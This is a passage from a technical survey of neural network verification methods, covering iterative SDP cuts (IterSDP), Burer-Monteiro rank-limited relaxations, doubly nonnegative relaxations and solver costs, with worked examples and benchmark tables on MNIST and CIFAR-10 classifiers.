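Even the leading approach cannot always get through the exponential number of cases. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 images per classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. The failure rate was 6.6% for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and 14.3% for a wider version of it. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable, without changing what the network computes. This makes queries harder because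 the verifier has more neurons to split.

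## Solving a sequence of convex problems along the objective

Branch and bound imposes a non-convex condition on every neuron it splits, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. A verifier can also add a single non-convex cut to an SDP and solve the resulting problem as a sequence of convex ones. This works when the cut lies in the direction of the margin, because the verifier then only has to search for the value of the bound.

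### Why a convex penalty gives no bound

It is tempting to leave the cut out of the constraints and penalise its violation in the objective. In the running example, with the cut X(x, x) ≤ x², the objective becomes the margin plus μ(X(x, x) − x²). As explained earlier, the global minimum of this objective is a valid lower bound, but the term −x² makes it hard to find. A convex solver needs a linear replacement for x². The natural choice is the tangent at some guess x̂, which turns the penalty into

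μ(X(x, x) − 2x̂x + x̂²).

The problem is now convex, but the penalty no longer always vanishes at true computations. A true computation has X(x, x) = x², so its penalty is μ(x − x̂)². The objective therefore overstates the margin of every true computation except those where x equals the guess x̂, and its minimum can lie above the exact minimum.

In the unsafe version of the running example, the margin is 0.4 − z1 + 2·z2 and its exact minimum is −0.1. With x̂ = 0 and μ = 2, the penalised SDP has a minimum of 0.275, at x = 1/4. This value is positive although the network is unsafe, so it is not a valid lower bound on the margin. Removing the penalty from the result gives 0.15, which is the network's true margin at x = 1/4 but not its worst margin. Subtracting the largest penalty that any true computation can incur, which is 2 here, gives a valid bound of −1.725, but this is far below the ordinary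 SDP's bound of −0.35.

Penalised SDPs are better suited to finding good feasible points. Madani, Kheirandishfard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Penalized Semidefinite Programming for Quadratically-Constrained Quadratic Optimization* that any suitably regular point close enough to the feasible set yields a penalty that recovers a feasible solution. They then repeat the process to look for better solutions. In verification, such a solution can show that a network is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

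### A cut along the objective

*Enhancing Semidefinite Relaxation for Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming via Penalty Methods* (Luo, Bai and Peng, 2019) constructs a penalty that keeps the bound valid when the objective is linear. It shows that the resulting relaxation can give tighter bounds than the standard SDP.

Write the margin as cᵀx + c₀, and let t = cᵀx and s = cᵀXc. In the form that Ma and Sojoudi give, restated for a minimum, the new objective is t − √(t² − s). The SDP requires s ≥ t², so the square root is a real number only if s = t². The penalty therefore acts as a constraint,

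cᵀXc = (cᵀx)²,

which is the φ-cut in the direction c combined with the half of the equation that the SDP already contains.

This constraint is still non-convex, but a convex problem can test whether any given value δ of t is compatible with it. The test minimises

s − 2δt + δ² = (t − δ)² + (s − t²).

The left-hand side is the earlier tangent penalty, with direction c and guess δ. It is linear in x and X, so minimising it over the relaxation is an ordinary SDP. Neither term on the right-hand side can be negative, and both are zero only if t = δ and s = t². The minimum is therefore zero exactly when the relaxation contains a point that satisfies the cut and has t = δ. The faulty penalty method added this expression to the margin and treated the total as a margin. Here the expression is the whole objective, and its minimum determines how far δ can safely move.

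### Raising the bound

The iteration works as follows:

1. Let δ be the minimum of t over the SDP.
2. Minimise s − 2δt + δ² over the SDP with the extra constraint t ≥ δ, and call the minimum F.
3. Replace δ with δ + √F and return to step 2, stopping when F is zero or below a chosen tolerance ε.

At every stage, δ + c₀ is a valid lower bound on the margin. Let t\* be the smallest value of t among the points of the SDP that satisfy the cut. Every true computation satisfies the cut, so t\* + c₀ is at most the exact minimum margin. At the start δ ≤ t\*, because the cut can only raise the minimum. The point that attains t\* has s = t², so the objective in step 2 equals (t\* − δ)² there. The minimum F is at most this value, so the new δ, which is δ + √F, is also at most t\*, and the same argument applies to each later stage.

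The value of t at the solution of step 2, written t̂, is also safe to report. Since s ≥ t², the minimum F is at least (t̂ − δ)², which gives

t̂ ≤ δ + √F ≤ t\*.

The next δ is therefore always at least as good a bound as t̂, and computing it takes only a square root.

Geometrically, the objective in step 2 is the squared distance between the vector of cᵀx and the point δe. A true computation puts this vector on the line through e, at distance |t − δ| from δe. If the SDP allows no vector within √F of δe, no true computation has t between δ and δ + √F, so δ can move to δ + √F.

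If the feasible set is closed and bounded, δ converges to t\*. Since δ never passes t\*, its steps must shrink to zero. F is zero at the limit, so some point satisfies the cut with t equal to that limit.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the relaxation allows all points with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ max(1/2 + t/2, t²). The smallest t it allows is 0. Adding the cut s = t² requires t² ≥ 1/2 + t/2, which means t ≥ 1 because t is nonnegative. The minimum is then t\* = 1.

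With δ = 0, step 2 minimises s. The minimum is 1/2, at t = 0, so δ rises to √(1/2), about 0.707. The objective is now s − 1.414t + 0.5, which is smallest at t = 1 and s = 1, where it equals (1 − 0.707)², about 0.086. Adding the square root of this minimum to δ raises it to exactly 1. The third problem gives F = 0, which confirms that the iteration has finished.

The running example converges more slowly. Its margin is 0.6 − z1 + 2·z2, so t = −z1 + 2·z2, and the SDP's minimum is t = −0.75. In the best solution of the auxiliary problem, x stays at 1/2 and the vector of z2 is zero. The vector of z1 lies on the circle whose diameter is the vector of x, with centre (1/4, √3/4) and radius 1/2. The smallest distance from (0.75, 0) to this circle is √7/4 − 1/2, about 0.161. The table adds the constant 0.6 to each value to give bounds on the margin.

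| Iteration | Bound at the start | Bound from t̂ | Bound from the next δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.028 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.082 |

The first iteration verifies the network, but only through the next δ. A method that reported t̂ would need a second iteration. The bounds approach the exact value, 0.1, so in this example the cut along the objective closes the whole gap in the limit. Each step closes only slightly more than half of the remaining gap, so no finite number of iterations reaches 0.1 exactly.

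A positive tolerance ε limits the number of iterations. Every iteration before the last has F > ε, so it raises δ by more than √ε. If δ starts at δ₁, there are at most 1 + (t\* − δ₁)/√ε iterations. Stopping early is safe. However, δ may still be well below t\*, because a small F means only that some point of the relaxation nearly satisfies the cut.

### Bisection and a single test

Zhu (2013), in *Linear and nonlinear semidefinite relaxations of some NP-hard problems*, had already introduced this kind of relaxation for worst-case linear optimisation, such as finding the largest loss that a market shock can cause in a network of banks. Zhu proposed an iteration that approximately solves the strongest version of the relaxation, and a bisection method that solves it under an additional assumption. Bisection repeatedly tests the middle of a range of values and discards half of the range.

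*Complexity Results and Effective Algorithms for Worst-Case Linear Optimization Under Uncertainties* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes a relaxation of worst-case linear optimisation as an SDP with one added non-convex quadratic cut. When the loss is fixed at a trial value, the squared terms cancel and the cut becomes linear. Bisection on the loss takes polynomial time.

The relaxation was very tight in their tests on bank networks, which covered ten problem sizes with five instances each. The average upper and lower bounds from a solver based on it agreed to four decimal places for seven sizes and differed by at most 0.0032 for the others. The solver took up to 212 seconds on average, while their branch-and-bound method never needed more than 74. For problems with more uncertain quantities, they added disjunctive cuts, which left a much smaller gap than the relaxation alone. *An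 efficient global algorithm for worst-case linear optimization under uncertainties* (2021) uses a secant search instead of bisection and establishes its global convergence.

In general, bisection needs an extra assumption because there can be gaps between the values of δ with F = 0. Even if F is positive at one value, the cut may allow a smaller one. These gaps are harmless in network verification because the margin is a continuous function of the input and the allowed inputs form a box, so the true margins fill an interval.

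Verification with the cut therefore needs only one SDP. It minimises s − 2δt + δ² with δ = −c₀, which corresponds to a margin of zero, and omits the constraint t ≥ δ. If the minimum F is positive, no allowed input has a margin of zero. If the margin is also positive at the reference input, it cannot be negative anywhere else without passing through zero, so the network is safe. The same reasoning shows that the margin is at least √F everywhere. In the running example, this test gives a bound of 0.057. The test succeeds whenever the full iteration would end with a positive bound, because zero then lies below every margin that the cut allows.

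### IterSDP

Lan and colleagues brought the iteration to neural networks in 2023, in a verifier called IterSDP. It starts from LayerSDP, which has one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. The vector c has nonzero entries only for the last hidden layer, so a cut along c affects only the last of these matrices directly. To tighten the others as well, Lan and colleagues add one constraint per matrix,

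vᵢᵀ(Pᵢ − pᵢpᵢᵀ)vᵢ = 0.

Here pᵢ is the vector containing 1 and the activations of the two layers, and the matrix Pᵢ represents pᵢpᵢᵀ. They describe the whole set of constraints as nonlinear and the resulting problem as non-convex.

With their rule for choosing vᵢ, only the last constraint is non-convex. For every other matrix, vᵢᵀpᵢ is a constant δᵢ plus the difference y − z for each neuron in the next layer that is active on all allowed inputs. Such a neuron has z = y, so these differences are zero and vᵢᵀpᵢ always equals δᵢ. The constraint is then vᵢᵀPᵢvᵢ = δᵢ², which is linear. In the last matrix, the entries of c replace the constant, so vᵢᵀpᵢ equals t, which varies.

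The linear constraints can still tighten the bound. For an always-active neuron, LayerSDP makes the numbers z and y equal but lets their vectors differ. For instance, if y = x + 2 and x lies in [−1, 1], the vector of y can be (2.5, √3/2) while that of z is (2.5, 0). Information about how the neuron varies with the input is then lost before the next layer. The new constraint requires the vectors of y − z to sum to zero over a layer's always-active neurons, so it adds nothing if the layer has none. Brown and colleagues had found squared network equations of this kind to be essential in their relaxation. A separate equation for each neuron would also be linear, and it would be stronger than one for the sum.

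IterSDP adds violations of these linear constraints to the auxiliary problem's objective, with a weight of 100,000, instead of imposing the constraints directly. The proof above still applies because the violations are zero at every true computation. The auxiliary SDP is about as large as LayerSDP. The verifier runs the iteration only when LayerSDP's bound is not positive, and stops once the new bound is positive.

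### Results on image classifiers

Lan and colleagues tested IterSDP on each network with the first 100 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of images that each method verified and the average solver time per image. The attack column is again an upper limit on the verified shares. The global SDP is the basic SDP, and β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method that α,β-CROWN extends.

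| Hidden layers | ε | Attack fails | IterSDP | LayerSDP | Global SDP | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.026 | 91% | 83% (3,749 s) | 75% (1,414 s) | 52% (6,760 s) | 78% (238 s) |
| 8 of 100 | 0.026 | 86% | 47% (625 s) | 35% (446 s) | 22% (2,148 s) | 69% (461 s) |
| 5 of 200 | 0.015 | 96% | 94% (5,597 s) | 92% (3,180 s) | 76% (25,850 s) | 84% (190 s) |
| 7 of 1,024 | 0.1 | 89% | 86% (2,509 s) | 83% (1,883 s) | none | not tested |
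| 7 of 1,024 | 0.3 | 34% | 33% (817 s) | 28% (404 s) | none | not tested |
| 2 of 20 (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 20% | 18% (4,264 s) | 17% (3,663 s) | 16% (7,804 s) | 17% (0.2 s) |

IterSDP verified more images than LayerSDP on all six networks, but took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long. The gains were substantial on the two networks with layers of 100 neurons, at 8 and 12 percentage points. On the other four they were between 1 and 5 points, where one point is a single image out of 100. On one of three smaller MNIST networks, IterSDP verified one more image than LayerSDP. On the other two, both methods reached the attack limit.

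IterSDP verified more images than β-CROWN on three of the four networks in the table where both ran. On the fourth, which has eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN verified 69% of the images to IterSDP's 47% and took less time. There, splitting neurons worked much better than adding one non-convex cut at the end. Even where IterSDP verified more, β-CROWN was 16 to about 21,000 times as fast. Since β-CROWN can keep splitting, it might have verified more images if given as much time as IterSDP.

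IterSDP also verified fewer images than LayerSDP did with the linear products that the same three researchers had added to it a year earlier. With the products, LayerSDP verified 90% and 70% of the images on the networks with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons. Both papers report the same attack limits and the same results for LayerSDP alone. Lan and colleagues point out that every SDP in the sequence can include the products, which would give a bound at least as tight as the products alone. They did not test this combination, so the experiments do not show how much the non-convex cut would add to the products.

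The reported results do not show which of IterSDP's own constraints produced the gains. The equations for always-active neurons are linear, so a verifier could add them to LayerSDP without iteration. Testing LayerSDP with only these equations added would show how much of the improvement depends on the cut along the objective.

The strongest evidence that IterSDP can handle larger models comes from the two networks with layers of 1,024 neurons. It verified 86% and 33% of images for these networks, while the global SDP verified none. Lan and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which a complete mixed-integer solver verified 67% and 7%. The complete solver did worse only because its computing time was limited.

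Some of the published figures call for caution. For the network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, Lan and colleagues report an average of 2.8 iterations at 167 seconds each. Adding LayerSDP's 446 seconds gives about 914 seconds, not 625. Their linear program also verified no images for the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, although Batten and colleagues had reported 21%. The SDP results do not have this problem, because the shares of images verified by LayerSDP match the earlier ones.

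### When one direction is not enough

Ma and Sojoudi object that the method of Luo, Bai and Peng imposes only one of the many φ-cuts that an exact solution needs, and that the SDP's solution probably satisfies this one already. The second point holds for the earlier example with z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and objective −z1 − z2, though not for the running example. In the earlier example, the SDP bound is about −2.41, while the exact value is −2. At the SDP's optimal solution, the vector of z1 is ((1 + √2)/2, 1/2) and the vector of z2 is ((1 + √2)/2, −1/2). Both tilt away from e, but the tilts cancel in the sum, so the cut along the objective already holds. The first auxiliary problem therefore gives F = 0, and the bound does not change. More iterations cannot help, because t\* equals the SDP bound.

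Lan and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to the minimum of the tightened relaxation, which can still lie below the exact minimum margin. In their experiments the bounds converged after finitely many iterations, but they leave open whether the number of iterations has a theoretical limit. They set the tolerance to zero, which requires exact convergence, and the running example shows that no general limit exists in that case. The lack of a limit matters little in practice, because the verifier stops once the bound is positive, and it averaged fewer than three iterations per image on every network.

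Numerical accuracy matters more, since the soundness proof assumes that F is the true minimum of the auxiliary problem. A solver that stops early may return too high a value, and δ + √F can then exceed t\*. The square root magnifies small errors near convergence. If F should be zero but the solver returns 10⁻⁶, δ rises by 0.001. In IterSDP, a leftover violation of 10⁻⁸ in one linear constraint adds 0.001 to the weighted objective, which can raise δ by about 0.03. The error carries over to the next auxiliary problem through the constraint t ≥ δ. A verifier can avoid this by replacing F with a lower bound from a feasible dual solution, which keeps every step valid even when the solver has not converged.

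## Limiting the rank and certifying the answer

Any feasible dual solution gives a valid lower bound, so a verifier can use a fast local solver to find a good point of a non-convex problem and then use the multipliers to prove a lower bound. Chiu and Zhang's 2023 verifier takes this approach. It limits the rank of the SDP matrix, which makes the problem non-convex but much smaller.

### A smaller problem with a rank limit

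The SDP's matrix P has one row for the constant 1 and one for each of the n inputs and activations. Chiu and Zhang keep the SDP's linear constraints and require

P ⪰ 0, rank of P ≤ r, trace of P ≤ R².

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the total squared length of all the vectors. R is large enough that the limit on the trace does not affect the solution. Let φᵣ be the smallest margin under these constraints. It never rises as r grows, and it equals the exact minimum at r = 1 and the ordinary SDP bound at r = n + 1.

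The saving comes from a substitution that Burer and Monteiro introduced in 2003. They write P = UUᵀ, where U has n + 1 rows and r columns. Any such product is positive semidefinite and has rank at most r, so the solver no longer has to enforce either condition. Each row of U is the vector that the SDP assigns to one variable, now in r dimensions. Chiu and Zhang place e along the first axis, so a variable's row consists of its value u and r − 1 further numbers v, which describe how far its vector tilts away from e. For a neuron with pre-activation y and activation z, the ReLU equation becomes

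z(z − y) + v_z·(v_z − v_y) = 0.

If every v is zero, this is the original equation.

For one of their test networks, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, P has about 485,000 distinct entries, while U has about 9,800 for r = 10. Papalia, Tian and colleagues (2024) report in *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* that, in robotics, solvers based on this factorisation handle matrices with tens of thousands of rows in seconds on a laptop, while general SDP solvers can struggle with hundreds. However, the constraints are now quadratic in U, so a local solver may stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

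### A bound from any multipliers

Give each linear constraint a multiplier, nonnegative for an inequality, and collect all the coefficients of P in a matrix S. For every feasible P, the margin is then at least z₀ + ⟨S, P⟩, where the number z₀ is the multiplier of the constraint that fixes the corner entry of P at 1. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is negative, ⟨S, P⟩ can be as low as that eigenvalue times the trace of P, but no lower. Hence

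margin ≥ z₀ + R²·min(0, smallest eigenvalue of S).

This holds for any multipliers with the right signs, so a bad local solution can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

In the unsafe version of the running example, the margin is 0.4 − z1 + 2·z2 and its true minimum is −0.1. A local solver can stop at x = −1/2 and return 0.4. The first-order conditions hold at that point with multipliers of 2 for both the first neuron's ReLU equation and the constraint z2 ≥ 0. These multipliers give z₀ = 0.4 and a matrix S whose smallest eigenvalue is −1/2. The trace of P is at most 3.25 for any true computation, so R² = 4 is large enough. The resulting bound, 0.4 − 4·(1/2) = −1.6, is loose but valid, and because it is negative, it does not certify the network as safe.

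### Raising the rank

Chiu and Zhang's algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with r = 2. Take the values u from a gradient-based attack on the network, and fill in the tilts v with small random numbers.
2. Minimise the margin over U with a general-purpose local solver, which also returns multipliers. Stop with an error if the first-order conditions do not hold closely enough.
3. Set any negative inequality multipliers to zero, form S and compute its smallest eigenvalue.
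4. If this eigenvalue is nonnegative or very close to zero, return the bound. Otherwise, use its eigenvector to add a column to U, increase r by 1 and return to step 2.

Step 4 gives the solver a way out of a local minimum. The margin and the constraints depend only on dot products between rows of U, so a new column of size t changes them by an amount proportional to t². If the column follows an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the net effect is to lower the margin, once small corrections elsewhere have restored the constraints. (The row for the constant must stay along e. If the eigenvector has entries ξ₀ for the constant and ξₖ for variable k, the new column therefore contains ξₖ − ξ₀uₖ. The published algorithm has a plus sign here, but the proof has the correct minus sign.)

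In the running example, with margin 0.6 − z1 + 2·z2, it is instructive to start from r = 1. The solver can then find the true worst case, x = z1 = 1/2 and z2 = 0, with a margin of 0.1. The simplest multipliers at this point give z₀ = 0.1 and a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.58, so the certified bound is only about −2.2. After the rank rises to 2, the vectors tilt apart and the solver can reach the SDP's solution, with a margin of −0.15. The multipliers there prove this value, because for every true computation

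margin + 0.15 = (1 + x − 2·z1)²/4 + (1 − x²)/4 + (3/2)·z2 + (z2 − x + 1/2)/2.

The square gives the matrix S, which has no negative eigenvalues. Raising the rank lowered the minimum from 0.1 to −0.15 and raised the certified bound from about −2.2 to −0.15, so the two are now equal.

### The certified bound cannot exceed the SDP's

The rank-limited problems all have the same dual, so whatever the value of r, the multipliers cannot certify a tighter bound than the ordinary SDP bound, which is −0.15 in the running example.

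Chiu and Zhang describe their relaxation as "always at least as tight as the SDP relaxation", which is true of the minimum φᵣ. But if φᵣ lies above the SDP bound, no multipliers can certify it, and the algorithm raises the rank until the minimum falls to the SDP bound. Their certification theorem therefore assumes that r is at least the highest rank of any optimal SDP solution, and at that rank φᵣ equals the SDP bound.

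This also affects the paper's claim that the non-convex relaxation overcomes the convex relaxation barrier. The basic SDP is convex and is already not subject to that barrier, and a convex solver with enough time and memory would obtain the same bounds. *SDP-CROWN*, which both of the paper's authors co-wrote, describes the stronger version of the verifier simply as a method that solves an SDP relaxation.

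### When the multipliers are reliable

The algorithm uses the multipliers that the local solver returns. Chiu and Zhang prove that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent if, at every neuron, the pre-activation has a nonzero value and its vector has a nonzero tilt (an inequality is active when it holds with equality). Multipliers then exist at a local minimum and are unique. If the point is also globally optimal and r is high enough, these multipliers certify the SDP bound.

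If the constraint gradients are not independent, suitable multipliers may not exist. For example, when minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only allowed point is x = 0. The constraint has zero slope there, so no multiple of that slope can balance the slope of the objective. Solvers can diverge or cycle near such points.

The multipliers may also exist without being unique. Suppose a neuron is inactive and all the tilts are zero. The gradients of the constraints z ≥ 0 and z(z − y) = 0 then point along z alone, so a change in one constraint's multiplier can be offset by a change in the other's. This happens at every true computation of the network, since all its vectors lie along e. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the solutions that would close the whole gap.

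Chiu and Zhang call their condition mild and compare it to the usual assumption that training does not get stuck at the kink of a ReLU. That comparison applies to the requirement of a nonzero value but not to the requirement of a nonzero tilt. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The rank-two solution of the running example violates it, because the second pre-activation, x − 1/2, has the value 0. The solution's multipliers are still unique, and they certify the bound.

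The proof also does not cover the stronger version of the verifier, which adds interval bounds on the hidden neurons. For a neuron that is always inactive, such a bound becomes z² + v·v ≤ 0, which causes the same problem as x² ≤ 0 unless the verifier removes the neuron first. These failures can prevent the verifier from certifying a network that the SDP could have certified, but they do not make any bound unsound.

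### How high the rank must go

In Chiu and Zhang's experience, a rank of at most 10 reduces the gap between the local minimum and the certified bound to about 10⁻⁸, but they note that a rigorous guarantee can require a rank of order √n.

The theoretical threshold depends on the number m of constraints. For SDPs with equality constraints, Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2018) proved in *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* that, for almost every objective, a local solver cannot get stuck at a suboptimal second-order point if r(r + 1)/2 exceeds the number of independent constraints. At a second-order point, no small step improves the objective to first or second order. Cifuentes (2019), in *On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs*, extended the result to inequalities, counting only those that can be active together.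 For the network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, up to 1,386 constraints can be active at once, including the limits on pixel values. The threshold is then r = 53, which gives U about 52,000 entries.

Waldspurger and Waters (2018), in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization*, proved that the rank threshold is nearly the best possible. At lower ranks, under reasonable assumptions, bad local minima exist for a non-negligible set of objectives, even when the SDP's solution has rank one. Exceptional objectives can still have bad local minima above the threshold. O'Carroll, Srinivas and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *The Burer-Monteiro SDP method can fail even above the Barvinok-Pataki bound*, constructed such objectives for an SDP that divides the n vertices of a graph into two groups. Their examples cover every rank from 2 to n/2, although the threshold is only about √(2n).

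A linear margin may be one of these exceptions. Cifuentes shows that bad points can exist only if the objective's matrix is a combination of constraint matrices plus a matrix of rank at most N − r, where N is the number of rows of P. The matrix of a linear margin has nonzero entries only in its first row and column, so its rank is at most 2. It therefore meets this condition unless r is nearly N, and the theorem does not rule out bad points at r = 53. One could add a tiny random matrix to the objective to avoid these exceptions, then subtract its largest possible effect from the bound.

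These results do not explain why small ranks succeed. *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (2021) describe the same pattern in other applications. When r is above the rank of the solution but below the threshold, the method seems to find the global minimum in almost all practical cases, and no theory explains why. A verifier does not have to rely on this pattern, because it checks S each time.

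### Results on image classifiers

Chiu and Zhang tested their method on three MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues' experiments, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. NOR-MNIST was trained normally, ADV-MNIST was trained adversarially, and LPD-MNIST was trained with a method designed to tighten the linear bound. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 correctly classified images each verifier certified and its average time per image. The allowed inputs form a ball or a box of the given radius. BM is the basic method, and BM-Full adds interval bounds on the hidden neurons. The linear program is the tightest one from Salman and colleagues.

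| Network | Allowed inputs | Attack fails | BM-Full | BM | α,β-CROWN | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MNIST | Ball, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| ADV-MNIST | Ball, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| LPD-MNIST | Ball, 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 708 (29 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| NOR-MNIST | Ball, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |
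| ADV-MNIST | Box, 0.10 | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 760 (124 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 (16 s) |
| ADV-MNIST | Box, 0.15 | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 366 (125 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 (15 s) |
| LPD-MNIST | Box, 0.15 | 727 | 672 (120 s) | 597 (132 s) | 672 (0.3 s) | 545 (12 s) |
| NOR-MNIST | Box, 0.05 | 401 | 267 (229 s) | 127 (154 s) | 238 (43 s) | 10 (5 s) |

BM-Full performs very well on balls. On ADV-MNIST at radius 1.0, the number of images it certifies is only 12 short of the limit set by the attack, compared with 102 for α,β-CROWN and 565 for the linear program. The advantage mostly disappears for boxes, where α,β-CROWN matches or beats BM-Full on ADV-MNIST and is about 6 to 40 times as fast. This difference fits the weakness of ordinary bound propagation on balls, described earlier.

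Chiu and Zhang ran the experiments on an Apple laptop, with a limit of 300 seconds for α,β-CROWN, which normally runs on powerful graphics processors. They conclude that their method takes five to ten times as long as the linear program, but for BM-Full with balls, the ratio in their results ranges from about 4 to 16. They did not run an ordinary SDP solver on the same networks, so the experiments show that the relaxation is tight but not how much time the rank limit saves.

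The interval bounds matter most where the basic SDP is loose. On ADV-MNIST at radius 1.0 they add only 5 images to the count, but on NOR-MNIST at radius 0.7 they roughly double it, from 187 to 381. They also become essential in deeper networks. Chiu and Zhang compared average lower bounds on networks with 4, 6 and 9 hidden layers. Without interval bounds, the method became loose at six layers and worse than the linear program at nine. Adding them kept its lower bounds much tighter than those of the linear program, which used the same interval bounds.

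Later tests in *SDP-CROWN* confirm that BM-Full's bounds are tight but slow to compute. On a small fully connected MNIST network with balls of radius 1.0, BM-Full certified 53% of 200 images, against an upper limit of 54%. The best branch-and-bound method certified 41%, and SDP-CROWN 32.5%. But BM-Full took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow to run on any of the other eight networks. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, although the number of variables grows much more slowly.

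### Factoring a tighter relaxation

A tighter relaxation can raise the limit on the certified bound. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the factorisation to the doubly nonnegative relaxation, which requires every entry of P to be nonnegative. Their method, (DNN)², uses a rank of 2. The limit is now the doubly nonnegative bound. In the running example, this raises it from −0.15 to the exact value, 0.1.

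The new constraints make the multipliers ambiguous. In the running example, P has seven rows, for 1, s, t, z1, w1, z2 and w2. The input slacks are s = x + 1 and t = 1 − x, and the other two slacks are w1 = z1 − x and w2 = z2 − x + 1/2. At the worst case, w1, z2 and w2 are all zero, so every product that involves one of them is also zero, and 15 of the off-diagonal constraints are active. U has only 7 × 2 = 14 entries, so the gradients of these 15 constraints cannot be linearly independent. The imbalance is worse in larger networks, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of variables.

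Because of this ambiguity, the check can fail even when the answer is correct. At the worst case, the multipliers found with r = 1 still satisfy all the first-order conditions, with zeros for the new constraints, but their matrix S has a negative eigenvalue, so they don't certify a useful bound. Another set of multipliers at the same point, given in the earlier hand-checkable certificate, proves the bound of 0.1. A local solver may return either set, so one failed check here doesn't show that the point is not optimal for the SDP, as it would if the multipliers were unique.

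### Searching for a certificate

Zhang and colleagues therefore search among all the valid multipliers. Given the local solution U, they maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S over all multipliers that satisfy three conditions:

- SU = 0, which is the first-order condition;
- the multiplier of every inactive inequality is zero;
- the inequality multipliers have the right signs.

The smallest eigenvalue is a concave function of the multipliers, so maximising it is a convex problem. If the maximum is zero or higher, the local solution is globally optimal for the doubly nonnegative relaxation and its margin is a valid lower bound. Since a numerical solver never satisfies the first two conditions exactly, the search allows errors about as large as those in the solver's multipliers.

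If the maximum is negative, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the point is not optimal, provided that the relaxation satisfies a regularity condition. They mention Slater's condition, which requires a positive definite P that meets all the constraints. No such P exists in this relaxation as Brown and colleagues wrote it, because the equation s + t = 2 and its square together force P to be singular. Slater's condition therefore can't be used to conclude from a negative maximum that the point is not optimal. A negative maximum can still provide a bound, since the formula with R² works for any multipliers of the right sign.

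They tested the method on small random networks with weights between −1 and 1 and compared its results with the exact minima from a mixed-integer solver. On 100 networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, it found the exact minimum in 95% of queries, and the search certified all of these. They then varied the width and depth, with 100 networks for each configuration. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the rank-two method found the relaxation's minimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the configuration. The search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries, the local solution matched the exact minimum but the search ran out of time before finding a certificate.

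When the local solver misses the global minimum, as it did in up to 16% of queries, the value it returns is not a valid lower bound. Chiu and Zhang would then raise the rank, but their proof that this helps requires the gradients to be independent. Zhang and colleagues leave the corresponding procedure for the doubly nonnegative relaxation to future work.

The larger unsolved problem is how much computation the certificate requires. Writing the smallest eigenvalue as a variable θ turns the search into maximising θ subject to S − θI ⪰ 0, which is an SDP with a matrix as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. Papalia and colleagues had warned that, without independent gradients, certification generally takes as much computation as solving the original SDP. The search is somewhat easier because it can stop as soon as it finds any S without a negative eigenvalue.

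The published timings do not include this step. They compare the rank-two local solve with an interior-point solver on networks with k hidden layers of k neurons each. The local solve was slower on small networks, but its running time grew much more slowly with k, and the interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11. But every weight in these tests was 1 and the input set was a single point, so one pass through the network would have given the answer. Neither the timings nor the accuracy tests used a trained network, and Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the relaxation is often exact for larger, trained networks.

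*Following a Unique Path* (Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot, 2026) suggests a faster search, developed for robotics SDPs whose redundant constraints also make the multipliers ambiguous. It adds −μ log det P, with μ small, to the objective, which keeps P positive definite and makes the solution unique for each μ. The dual matrix is then μ times the inverse of P, so it is also unique. The method starts from the local solution and looks for a certificate near it, along the path that these unique solutions trace as μ changes. On simulated robotics problems, it ran up to a thousand times as fast as the best direct solvers.

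Using it for (DNN)² raises two problems. First, it assumes that every optimal solution of the relaxation has rank one. This fails if a network has several equally bad worst cases, because the average of the corresponding solutions is also optimal and has a higher rank. Second, log det P is defined only when P is positive definite, and the squared network equations prevent this. A verifier would have to eliminate the variables that those equations make redundant before using it.

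## Limits of the solvers: size, lost interior points and rounding

A convex relaxation is useful only if a solver can finish solving it and return a reliable bound. Every added constraint makes the problem larger. Some also shrink the region through which standard solvers move, until the solver stalls or returns a wrong value. Rounding errors also matter more, because a tight bound leaves less room for them.

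### What a constraint costs

Most SDP verifiers use interior-point methods, which start from a positive definite matrix P and approach the optimum in steps. Each step solves a linear system with one equation per constraint. If P has n rows and there are m constraints, each step takes O(n³m + n²m² + m³) time and O(n² + m²) memory, according to Lan and colleagues.

Take an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. P has 985 rows, for the 784 pixels, the 200 neurons and the constant 1. (Chiu and Zhang, who use the same example, count 986.) The basic SDP has one constraint per pixel, three per neuron and one for the corner entry, so m = 1,385. Ignoring constant factors, the three terms add up to

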